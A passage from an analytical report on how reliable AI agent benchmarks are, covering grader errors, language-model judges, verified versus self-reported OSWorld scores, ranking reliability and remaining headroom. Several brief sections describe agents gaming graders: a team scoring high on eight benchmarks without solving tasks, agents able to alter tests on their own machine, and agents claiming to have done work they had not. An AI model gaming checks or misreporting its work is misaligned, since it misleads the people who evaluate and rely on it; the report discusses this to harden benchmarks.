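ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the number of places an agent moved in the ranking, and a ρ of 1 means no agent moved. With 19 agents, a ρ of 0.958 means the squared moves add up to about 48. If one agent jumped six places and pushed six others down one each, the total would be only 42. So the correlation is good evidence that strong agents stayed well above weak ones, but weaker evidence that the top three stayed in order.

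Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, put more weight on changes in ranking. They had an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those in benchmarks for agents and tool use. They found that removing the flagged tasks changed model rankings and raised average performance on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%.

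The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because some agents can change places even with a correlation of 0.958. Also, Wang and colleagues removed tasks, whereas Buchanan and colleagues repaired them, and chance affects a ranking more when it is based on fewer tasks. Some of the removed tasks may have been hard but sound. In a check on Terminal-Bench 2, 58% of the automated findings closely matched defects that the maintainers had fixed independently. This is a minimum for the share of findings that were correct, since the maintainers hadn't found every defect.

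Small comparisons are the most vulnerable to errors in tasks and graders. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks GPT-5.5 completed in the review by Gan and colleagues. The agent had a memory aid in all four settings, and in two of them it also had a guide that described useful steps but didn't contain the answers.

| Setting | According to the grader | After human review | Correct work rejected (β) |
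|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

According to the grader, the agent without the guide completed six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 steps. After human review, the difference was one task. At 15 steps, the guide seemed to make no difference, but after review the agent had completed three more tasks with it than without it. Chance may explain why β differed between settings, and it could also explain the corrected differences. Either way, a developer who relied on the grader to choose a step limit could have been misled.

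### When a language model does the grading

Fixed rules can't easily check whether an email is appropriate or whether an edited photograph looks as the user wanted. For these cases, *OSWORLD 2.0* uses a language model that answers yes-or-no questions about specific requirements. Its answers determine the 11.53% of the total score mentioned earlier, and at most half of the score on any one task. Before accepting a prompt for the model, the team tested it on correct work and on incorrect work that looked similar.

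The team compared four models as judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human verdicts most often, at 98.5%. Two of the others were sometimes stricter than people. Judgments about text were generally more reliable than those about images.

A small error rate can matter when a task has several such checkpoints. If the judge is right 98.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept all five checkpoints of a correctly finished task 93% of the time (0.985⁵). Under binary completion, the other 7% of correct runs will count as failures.

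The agreement rate also depends on what the judge is given. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their recorded runs, the number of wrongly rejected runs fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

A script's agreement with a model is weaker evidence that the script grades correctly than its agreement with people. *TimeWarp* reports that its scripts and a GPT-5.1 judge gave the same verdict on 99.87% of a set of recorded runs. That suggests the scripts rarely make odd mistakes with formatting, but both could still be wrong if they relied on the same wrong reference answer.

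Terminal-Bench 3 is stricter. Its reviewers allow a model as judge only in rare cases, and only when the task's author can show that the judge essentially never errs, for example by showing that several different models always reach the same verdict (Bercovich, 2026, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*). This rule suits command-line tasks because they usually leave something that a script can test. A desktop benchmark that followed it would probably have to leave out much creative work.

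### Checks before release

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, got high scores on eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks, as Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. Benchmark designers therefore have to make graders secure as well as accurate.

The most direct protection is to grade the work on a separate machine, because an agent can change much of the machine it works on. The grading machine should have its own copy of the tests and reference answers and receive only the finished work from the agent. If the tests have to run on the agent's machine, designers can copy them there after the agent has stopped. Bercovich also recommends testing the agent's work with a fresh copy of any software that came with the task.

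Designers can also test the grader by giving it work whose quality they already know. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used such checks in *Veritas* to decide which official verdicts they could trust. The table combines several of their checks with people solving the tasks again.

| Check | What a bad result reveals |
|---|---|
| Submit the reference solution | The task is broken, or the grader rejects correct work |
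| Submit no work at all | The grader gives credit for nothing |
| Submit a damaged or unfinished solution | The grader is too lenient |
| Delete one of the grader's tests and grade the samples again | If no verdict changes, the samples don't probe that requirement |
| Grade the same work three times | The grader is inconsistent |
| Have somebody else solve the task from the instruction alone | The instruction is ambiguous or leaves something out |

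The do-nothing check takes little effort and can uncover large errors. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, beating an agent based on GPT-4o. Many of the requests were impossible by design, and for those the grader passed any agent that left the records unchanged.

OSWorld has a milder version of this problem. An agent that immediately replied FAIL to every task would pass the 30 impossible ones and score about 8%, more than the 5.26% that GPT-4V scored from screenshots in 2024. Publishing that baseline beside agents' results would help readers interpret low scores.

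Submitting the reference solution can't reveal that an instruction is ambiguous, because the task's author already knows what the instruction is supposed to mean. Bercovich warns that a reference solution that goes straight to the answer, without first investigating the problem, may depend on something only the author knows. He also advises reading the records of failed attempts to see whether the agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair.

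For OSWorld 2.0, two people independently completed each task and checked the scoring. Several leading agents then attempted each task, and the team checked their runs for solutions the task's author hadn't foreseen. The team also looked for ways to earn credit without completing the task. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops, a driving route would pass. The team revised tasks with such problems and removed those that remained ambiguous or impossible.

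Language models can help write graders, but they still make many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.2, an open model, write graders from only the task description and starting files. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. Their own system, Veritas, scored 0.79 on a newer version of τ-bench but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Code scored 0.59 on Terminal-Bench after they gave it Veritas's methods.

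Human review also misses errors. Zhang and colleagues note that 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. A year later, another team found that 26 of those 500 had tests that accepted incorrect fixes.

OSWorld 2.0 may have undiscovered errors too. Its team had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour of four models on all 108 tasks, and people then checked the labels. Each model had between 33 and 46 runs labelled as having a possible mismatch between the intended result and what the environment or grader recorded. That label also covers expired sessions and unexpected resets, so probably far fewer runs were graded wrongly, but the team doesn't report how many mismatches changed a score.

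## Do record scores hold up when someone else runs them?

When OSWorld's maintainers list a result for a model under the settings its developer used, their score and the developer's usually agree within two points. Only a few such pairs exist, and they include few of the highest scores. Closely matched agents can easily swap ranks, and a new record often comes from a single run.

### How does an OSWorld score become verified?

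XLANG Lab keeps developers' self-reported scores separate from its verified table, which it has shown by default since July 2025. To verify a score, the lab runs the developer's code itself on Amazon's cloud, and the developer supplies a public report on how the agent works. The lab can use up to 50 virtual machines at once, which cuts a full run from more than ten hours to minutes. It tested many of the first agents with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps.

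A trusted institution can send its own recorded runs for inspection instead of having its agent rerun. On the official page, Xie and colleagues describe all the verified results as "evaluated by our team", and Yutori's copy of the table has no column showing how each score was verified. Readers therefore can't tell which scores come from a rerun.

Few verified scores come from repeated runs. Yutori's August 2026 copy of the scores lists 68 results for models that work from the screen, without an accessibility tree or extra coding tools. Of these, 55 come from a single run, including the top score, Claude Fable 5's 86.0%. In the top 18, every score comes from one run except that of H Company's Holo3, which comes from two. Where a standard deviation across repeated runs is listed, it is between 0.4 and 2.2 points.

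### Developers' scores beside the verified ones

Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard of mostly self-reported OSWorld scores, with notes on the settings. For seven of its 23 entries from September 2026, Yutori's copy has a row for the same model without an outside harness. Each verified score in the table below comes from one run, limited to 50 steps for Operator and 100 for the others.

| Model | Developer's score | Verified score | Difference | How the settings compare |
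|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% (five runs) | 86.0% | +1.0 | Same step limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% (four runs) | 62.9% | +1.5 | Same step limit; developer used the official framework |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.0 | Developer's step limit not stated |
| OpenAI Operator | 32.6% | 31.3% | −1.3 | Same step limit; developer tested before the 2025 repairs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 72.1% | −6.4 | Same step limit; developer used a revised harness |
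| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.8% | 5.0% | −3.8 | Developer's step limit not stated |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.9% | 3.9% | −2.0 | Developer's step limit not stated |

Chance can explain the differences for Fable 5, Sonnet 4.5 and Operator. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the coding experiment described earlier, the difference between one run and a five-run average has a standard error of 1.6 points. The Operator comparison is the strictest of these because XLANG Lab built its own harness for the model, though it calibrated the harness in preliminary experiments.

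The exact match for Kimi K2.5 is weaker evidence of replication than it looks, because both scores may come from the same run. With the same standard deviation, two independent runs would complete the same number of tasks only about one time in twenty. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, may have submitted its own run through the trusted-institution route.

A change of harness probably explains most of the gap for Sonnet 4.6. The verified run dates from March 2026, before Anthropic published scores from its revised harness, which raised another Claude model's score by 5.8 points. The two Qwen models scored 43% and 34% below their published results. Their developer probably used the original tasks, but without knowing its step limit and prompts, nobody can tell whether the task repairs, the harness or the original measurement caused the drop.

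The step limit is easy to overlook in such comparisons. The verified table also lists Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps. Someone who compared that row with Anthropic's 61.4% might wrongly conclude that the result had failed to replicate.

These seven pairs support the published levels for some models but provide little evidence about the newest records. Eight of Steel.dev's entries are at 80% or above, and only one of them, Fable 5's, has a counterpart in Yutori's copy. Some of the others may have appeared too late for the August table.

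Outside teams sometimes score higher than the developer. Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the verified table lists the same model in four outside harnesses, all with a limit of 100 steps. Agent S3 averaged 66.0% over five runs and UiPath's harness scored 67.1%, both within a point of Anthropic's figure. HIPPO Agent reached 74.5% and VLAA-GUI 76.3%, which suggests that the model can score higher than Anthropic reported when its harness gives it more help.

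Other runs can also score higher than the verified one. *CURA* (2026), a paper on detecting agents' failures, reports two such results on what appears to be the usual 361-task OSWorld set. A pipeline built on Qwen 3.7 Plus completed 290 tasks (80.3%), compared with 73.3% in the verified table. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 113 (31.3%), compared with 27.4% in the table.

*CURA* counted a task as passed only if it earned at least 99% of the marks, so lenient scoring doesn't explain these higher figures. UI-TARS averaged 53 steps per task, so the 100-step row is the right comparison. Chance could explain much of its 3.9-point gain, but Qwen's seven-point gain is too large for that and more likely comes from the pipeline.

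### Web agents that fell from 90% to 30%

The largest apparent drop in published scores involves web agents. By early 2025, OpenAI and the developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, had reported success rates close to 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. Xue and colleagues then tested six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements.

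| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

This was a different test, so the lower scores aren't in themselves a failed replication. Online-Mind2Web covers 136 websites, while WebVoyager covers only 15. Xue and colleagues also started each task on the relevant website and told the agents not to use Google Search.

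The ban on Google made a difference because many WebVoyager tasks can be completed through a Google search. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It completed 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web.

Scores on the easiest tasks also suggest that difficulty explains much of the fall. On tasks that took a person at most five steps, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%, close to the published WebVoyager scores. Across all six agents, success fell by an average of 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

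A lenient judge probably inflated some of the earlier scores as well. Browser Use's developers had relied on WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model that reads the agent's final answer and screenshots. When an agent claims to have done something it hasn't, this judge often marks the task as a success. When Xue and colleagues applied the same method, using GPT-4o, to Browser Use's runs on Online-Mind2Web, the judge agreed with the human verdict on 71.3% of them.

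People passed 30.0% of Browser Use's runs, and the judge's verdicts differed from theirs on 28.7% of runs. If every difference was a failure that the judge passed, the judge would have reported a score of 58.7%. On these tasks, a lenient judge could therefore explain at most about half of the 60-point fall. The rest would have to come from the harder tasks, the stricter rules, or changes to the agent and the websites.

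Operator's total drop was also about 30 points. Plausibly, the harder test lowered both agents' scores by roughly that much, and Browser Use's published score was inflated by up to another 30 points. But the judge may have been more or less lenient on WebVoyager's own tasks. To find out, someone would have to run the same agents on those tasks again and have people judge the results.

The retest is also weaker evidence about the lower-ranked agents than Xue and colleagues suggest. They say that many recent agents did worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. But SeeAct beat Browser Use by only two of the 300 tasks, or about 0.7 points, and a score of 30% on that many tasks has a task-sampling error of 2.6 points. The results do show, surprisingly, that three newer agents were no clear improvement on SeeAct.

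Later records on Online-Mind2Web need the same care, because the choice of judge can change the score by more than ten points. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge, WebJudge, scored Operator's runs at 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. Human evaluators scored the same runs at 61.3%.

### What did the Holistic Agent Leaderboard repeat?

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by having one team run many models with the same software. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a total cost of about $40,000. Three of the benchmarks involve the web (Online-Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA). The others cover coding, science and customer service, and none uses a desktop.

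Their software gives every agent the same simple interface, runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines, and logs every model call. On Online-Mind2Web, they tested models in two harnesses, Browser-Use and SeeAct. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct.

The project adds more new measurements than replications. Kapoor and colleagues found no earlier results for any of their models on AssistantBench. They found only three on Online-Mind2Web, and none was listed with either of the two harnesses. Only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for four or more of the models in a single harness. The team used only AssistantBench's 33 public tasks, out of 214 in total. OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% on them and GPT-5 scored 35.2%, a difference of about one task.

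Most of the project's results come from single runs because cost limited how often the team could repeat a test. A full run of Online-Mind2Web cost more than $450 on average, and the team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because it expected a bill of about $20,000.

Confirming a small difference between two agents can be expensive. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored two points apart. Running the SeeAct agent cost $171, and running the Browser-Use agent cost $1,577. By the earlier calculation, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, which would have cost about $15,700 in total.

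### Why might an outside run score too low?

Developers can argue that outsiders' tests understate what a model can do, partly because of the API, the interface through which a program sends requests to the model. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that its newer API raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and the standard one. Kapoor and colleagues used OpenAI's older API and list this as a limitation of their results.

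The company hosting an open model can also lower its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts on a set of science questions and found that some hosts returned errors, empty replies or answers cut off too early. These problems were worse for newer models than for established ones, so early outside tests of a new model are especially at risk. Epoch AI's test didn't use an agent, but an agent makes many calls to the model per task, and any of them could fail in the same way.

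Kapoor and colleagues describe similar faults in agent tests. An agent that hits a limit on requests may stop without reporting an error, and the grader then counts the run as a wrong answer. The hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so testers could have run two different models without noticing. Settings with the same name can also differ. The software that Kapoor and colleagues used sets "high" reasoning to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its levels mean.

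Faults in the harness or environment can affect a large share of attempts. A language model reviewed the AssistantBench logs and found a barrier, such as a crashed browser, in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. Some of the affected failed runs would have failed anyway, and the logs don't show how many would have succeeded without the barrier.

These are good reasons to doubt a single low score from an outside tester, but they don't show that the developer's higher score is right. Epoch AI warns that people who customise a harness for each model may end up tuning it to the test. A developer can address both concerns by publishing the harness and the recorded runs, so that outsiders can look for faults on either side.

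### Do rankings hold up?

The seven models compared above rank in the same order in the developers' figures and the verified ones. That is encouraging, but most of their scores are too far apart for small changes to affect the order. The closest pair is Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kimi's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4 in the verified figures.

Whether a ranking holds up also depends on what it is supposed to rank. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed an enlarged set of results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They asked how well its rankings would survive a change of tasks or harness. For a ranking of models, their measure of reliability is

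reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n*ₜ + *H*/*n*ₕ + *E*/(*n*ₜ*n*ₕ))

Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *T* is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, and *H* is the variance from some doing better in particular harnesses. *E* is the remaining variance, including chance, and *n*ₜ and *n*ₕ are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. A value near 1 means the ranking mostly reflects lasting differences between the models.

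Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness. For models alone, it ranged from 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.841. The leaderboard is therefore far more reliable for choosing between GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude in Browser-Use than for judging which of the two models is better in general.

Adding tasks would hardly help, because the variation from harnesses, *H*/*n*ₕ, doesn't depend on the number of tasks. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of the Online-Mind2Web model ranking would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, and the variation from harnesses would still be about five and a half times as large as the variation from lasting differences between models.

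The exact figures for Online-Mind2Web are uncertain because they come from only two harnesses and 13 models. Hardy and colleagues estimated the expected agreement between model rankings from two harnesses at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Even at the upper end, many models could change places. They also found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

A leaderboard can be reliable as a whole without reliably ranking agents that have similar scores. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which covers command-line tasks, gives each agent at least five attempts at each of 89 tasks. To see how much the gap between two agents depends on the choice of tasks, one can draw 89 tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculate the gap, and do this many times. If the gap often changes sign, the results don't show which agent is better.

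By this test, 24 of the 25 adjacent pairs on that leaderboard are statistically tied. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. But only 23% of all 325 pairs are tied, so the leaderboard separates strong agents from weak ones. Rerunning the same tasks would do little to break the ties, because precision is limited mainly by the number of tasks.

Even a ranking that replicates on OSWorld may change on other tasks. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set their own computer tasks. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical machines, and the person who set it chose the better agent. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, had led the first verified OSWorld table with 60.8%, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the arena, people judged Claude's work correct 52.0% of the time and CoAct-1's 41.8%.

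CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The reversal suggests that OSWorld's ranking is a poor guide to which agent people will find more useful, but it doesn't show that the OSWorld result was wrong, since the tasks and judges were different.

### How much does a new record prove?

A record score is more likely than an ordinary one to have benefited from luck, because people pick it out for being the highest. Suppose five equally good agents each make one run, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be 1.7 points above the agents' true average. A rerun of the winner will probably give a lower score, even if nobody made a mistake.

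The same model's score can vary by several points from one run to the next. *SoftwareGym* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro scored 72.6%, 70.1% and 68.5% on the same 244 OSWorld tasks. Its score on the spreadsheet tasks alone fell from 87.2% to 70.2%. If the team had published only its best run, the overall score would have been 2.2 points above the average of the three. Sahu and Pandey (2026), cited in the *cua-speedrun* paper, also found claims from single runs unreliable.

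Some records depend on more than one attempt at each task. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten single-attempt runs in the verified table. A version that makes ten attempts at each task and picks one scored 69.9%. The table marks such entries in its "Multi-rollout" column, but readers who see only the score in a headline can't tell which method produced it.

Other errors enter when people copy or collect results. Steel.dev lists UiPath's agent with Claude Opus 4.5 at 53.6%. In Yutori's copy, that score belongs to a September 2025 version with GPT-5, and the Opus 4.5 version scored 67.1%. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a set of results on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They had spent about $1,000 before discovering that the example file supplied with the official agent contained tasks from the test.

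Different leaderboards list different record holders for OSWorld. At the end of September 2026, Steel.dev ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first, with a self-reported 86.1%, although Yutori's copy of the verified table had listed Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2% since early August.

The 90.2% score comes from one run, but luck is unlikely to explain its whole lead over Claude Fable 5. In the verified table, the lead is 4.2 points, or about 15 tasks. That is twice the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, which is about 2.1 points. Adding the five runs behind Anthropic's own figure brings Fable 5's average to 85.2% and increases the lead to about three standard errors.

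Intelligence-Indeed Agent is probably better than Fable 5 on these 361 tasks. But the table lists it as an agentic framework that can also act by writing code, while the Fable 5 entry had no such tools. The record score measures the whole system, so it isn't evidence that the agent's underlying model is better than Fable 5.

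## How do designers leave room for improvement, and how long does it last?

Designers leave room for improvement by writing tasks that people can do but the best agents usually can't. On OSWorld, that room lasted about two years. On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, the best reported completion rate rose from 20.6% to above 45% in about ten weeks. A low starting score helps a benchmark stay hard for longer, but how quickly agents improve on the tasks matters more and is hard to predict.

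### Usable headroom

If correct work can't pass some of a benchmark's tasks, the gap between the best current score and 100% overstates the room for improvement. The actual room is the gap between the best current score and the highest score that correct work could earn.

Epoch AI's reviewers judged about 36 of OSWorld's 361 tasks invalid. If correct solutions fail all of them, the highest possible score is about 325/361, or 90%. Claude Fable 5's verified score of 86.0% then leaves room for about four points of improvement rather than 14.

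Tasks that an agent can pass without skill raise the bottom of the scale. On OSWorld, an agent that replies FAIL to every task scores about 8%, because some tasks are impossible by design. The useful part of the scale is therefore the 82 points between 8% and 90%, and Fable 5 has covered 78 of them. In 2024, the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested scored 12.24%, so it had covered only about four.

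Intelligence-Indeed Agent has reached 90.2%, which is at this estimated ceiling. Epoch AI's reviewers may have been too strict, or later repairs may have fixed some of the tasks. An agent can also pass a faulty task by guessing what the task writer meant or by having seen the expected answer. Gains this close to the ceiling are therefore weak evidence of greater skill.

### Which tasks separate agents?

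A task separates agents best when about half of them pass it. If five of ten agents pass, the task separates 5 × 5 = 25 of the 45 pairs of agents. If nine pass, it separates only nine pairs, and if all ten pass or all ten fail, it separates none. With *n* agents, of which a share *p* pass, the number of separated pairs is *n*² × *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.5 and is the same at *p* = 0.1 as at *p* = 0.9.

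The same expression appears in the Rasch model, which test designers use to place people and questions on one scale. It gives an agent of ability θ the following chance of completing a task of difficulty *z*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*))

The slope of this curve is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small difference in ability changes the chance of success most when that chance is one half. Statisticians call *p*(1 − *p*) the information in the task. The standard error of an agent's estimated ability is 1/√(Σ*p*(1 − *p*)), summed over the tasks. Reaching a standard error of 0.20 takes 100 tasks that the agent passes half the time, or 526 tasks that it passes 95% of the time.

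A score of zero is as uninformative as a perfect one, because any sufficiently low ability would explain it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* page fits a version of this model to results from 192 test subjects on 89 command-line tasks. For each of 22 subjects, every recorded result was the same, so the model couldn't assign that subject a definite ability.

Designers still have a reason to aim for low scores at launch, since agents improve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and considers a benchmark already dead if they score 80%. It also describes a stricter rule from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement.

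The low end of that range is impractical for most computer-use benchmarks. With 108 tasks, the lowest score above zero is 0.9%, and chance can easily change the ranking of agents that complete one, two or three tasks. A benchmark can also separate agents clearly when the top score is fairly high. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%.

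### How OSWorld filled up

The table shows how the OSWorld record rose. The first score comes from Xie and colleagues, and the other scores and their dates come from Yutori's copy of the verified table.

| Date | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent at launch | 12.2% |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, choosing from ten attempts | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, choosing from ten attempts | 72.6% |
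| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

In December 2025, an agent that made ten attempts at each task raised the record above the human score of 72.36%. About two months later, HIPPO Agent became the first agent in the table to pass the human score with a single attempt at each task.

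The human score measures what students new to the software usually manage, so it isn't an upper limit. People who use LibreOffice every day would presumably do better. Students may also fail different tasks. If two students each failed 27.64% of the tasks, independently of each other, about 92% of the tasks would be completed by at least one of them (1 − 0.2764²). The comparison with the human score is also imperfect because the students attempted the original tasks, many of which XLANG Lab repaired in 2025.

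*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does not treat reaching human level as saturation, because a benchmark may still distinguish between agents that are better than people. OSWorld did so for a while after HIPPO Agent passed the human score, with the record rising another 16 points in five months.

A stricter measure can restore some room for improvement on old tasks. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) wrote out the steps a person would take for each of the 369 tasks and compared them with the recorded steps of 16 agents. The best agent had a success rate of 42.5% but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure, which penalises unnecessary steps. Leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as needed. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes most people less than 30 seconds.

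### What OSWorld 2.0 asks for

XLANG Lab designed OSWorld 2.0 to resemble an afternoon of office work. At the September seminar on *OSWORLD 2.0*, project co-lead Mengqi Yuan called the original OSWorld "nearly saturated", although agents still struggled with real work.

The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original. About 65% of the tasks require at least two applications or web services. According to the paper, a task's length should come from steps that depend on each other, not from repetition or unrelated jobs strung together.

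In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's rules and then collects evidence from emails and a bank account. One receipt shows several dollar amounts, only one of which is right. The form also requires an employee number that appears only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes one figure. If the documents contradict each other, the agent should ask the simulated user.

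The table lists the ten sources of difficulty that the team labelled. A task can have several, and the average is 2.7.

| What the task demands | Tasks (of 108) |
|---|---|
| Combining facts from several sources | 46 |
| Precise placement, geometry or timing | 45 |
| Finding information that the instruction leaves out | 43 |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 |
| Deciding which of several conflicting sources is right | 39 |
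| Editing images, video, sound or 3D models | 30 |
| Following a tutorial | 22 |
| Reacting to new messages during the task | 10 |
| Acting on a screen that keeps moving | 6 |
| Asking the user about missing or wrong information | 6 |

About 90% of these tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each program from tutorials and then built the tasks. Questionnaire respondents found it hard to judge how complex a task should be. A language model produced many ideas quickly, but they tended to use unrealistic files and combine unrelated operations.

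For tasks based on video tutorials, the team rejected any that an agent could solve with a script or without watching the video. It kept videos short enough for leading agents to process, since even they struggled beyond about 30 minutes.

OSWorld 2.0's grader checks the finished work against an average of 27.25 requirements, or checkpoints, per task. Important or difficult checkpoints carry more weight. Binary completion counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average credit earned. Epoch AI's chart of the results uses binary completion.

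### From 20.6% to 45% in ten weeks

In the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 20.6% of the tasks completed and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. The weakest three models completed 2.8% to 4.6%, with partial scores of about 22%.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than a day before the September seminar. The model completed more than 45% of the tasks and had a partial score above 60%. Some of that gain may have been available in June, because the paper didn't test Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released.

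As of 5 December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0*, with 44.33% completion and a partial score of 77.67%. The leaderboard doesn't include Fable 5.1 or newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the real record may be higher.

The Opus 5 entry probably leaves out some tasks, because 44.33% matches 43 out of 97 but no whole number out of 108. If the other 11 tasks counted as failures, Opus 5 would score 39.8%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is second with 39.25%, which matches 42 out of 107, or 38.9% if the missing task counts as a failure. Opus 5 would then lead by one task, or about 0.9 points, instead of five points. The original paper also has missing results, with one total for Claude Opus 4.7 given out of 107 tasks.

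Another leaderboard entry for Opus 5, with the same effort setting and the same kind of tool, scored only 31.43%. By the earlier estimate for this benchmark, two single runs would typically differ by about three points by chance, but these two entries differ by 13. The runs probably differed in some other way, but the leaderboard doesn't show how.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

A small improvement on each checkpoint can raise binary completion quickly. Suppose every task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each one independently with probability *q*. Its completion rate is then *q*²⁷. To go from completing 20.6% of tasks to completing 45%, the agent would only need to raise *q* from 94.3% to 97.1%.

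The observed partial scores rule out this simple model. If Opus 4.8 passed each checkpoint independently 94.3% of the time, its partial score would be about 94.3%, however the team weighted the checkpoints, but it was 54.8%. An agent that independently passed each checkpoint 54.8% of the time would complete about one task in 11 million. Differences in the number of checkpoints per task would explain the results only if more than a third of the tasks had just one or two.

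Failures must therefore cluster in some tasks. Opus 4.8 earned full marks on about a fifth of the tasks and averaged 43% on the rest. Tasks differ in difficulty, and one mistake can make an agent fail several checkpoints. Yuan pointed out that an agent can't finish a calculation without first collecting the right numbers. Opus 5, in its top entry, averaged about 60% on the tasks it didn't finish, so the newer model seems to get further on such tasks.

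The two measures can also rank agents differently. With several actions per turn, Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate was 5.2 points above GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5's partial score was 0.6 points higher. Completion is closer to what a user needs, since an employer may reject a claim with one wrong figure. The partial score better shows how far agents are from finishing. An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task would have a completion rate of zero and a partial score of 96%. Judged by completion rate, the benchmark would look far from solved, although one more improvement could be enough to solve it.

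### Harder tasks can separate close rivals

Terminal-Bench 3.0, a command-line benchmark, is harder than an older version, and the maintainers give six models' scores on both, which allows a direct comparison. Version 3.0 has 74 tasks, and the best agent at launch completed 34.4% of them.

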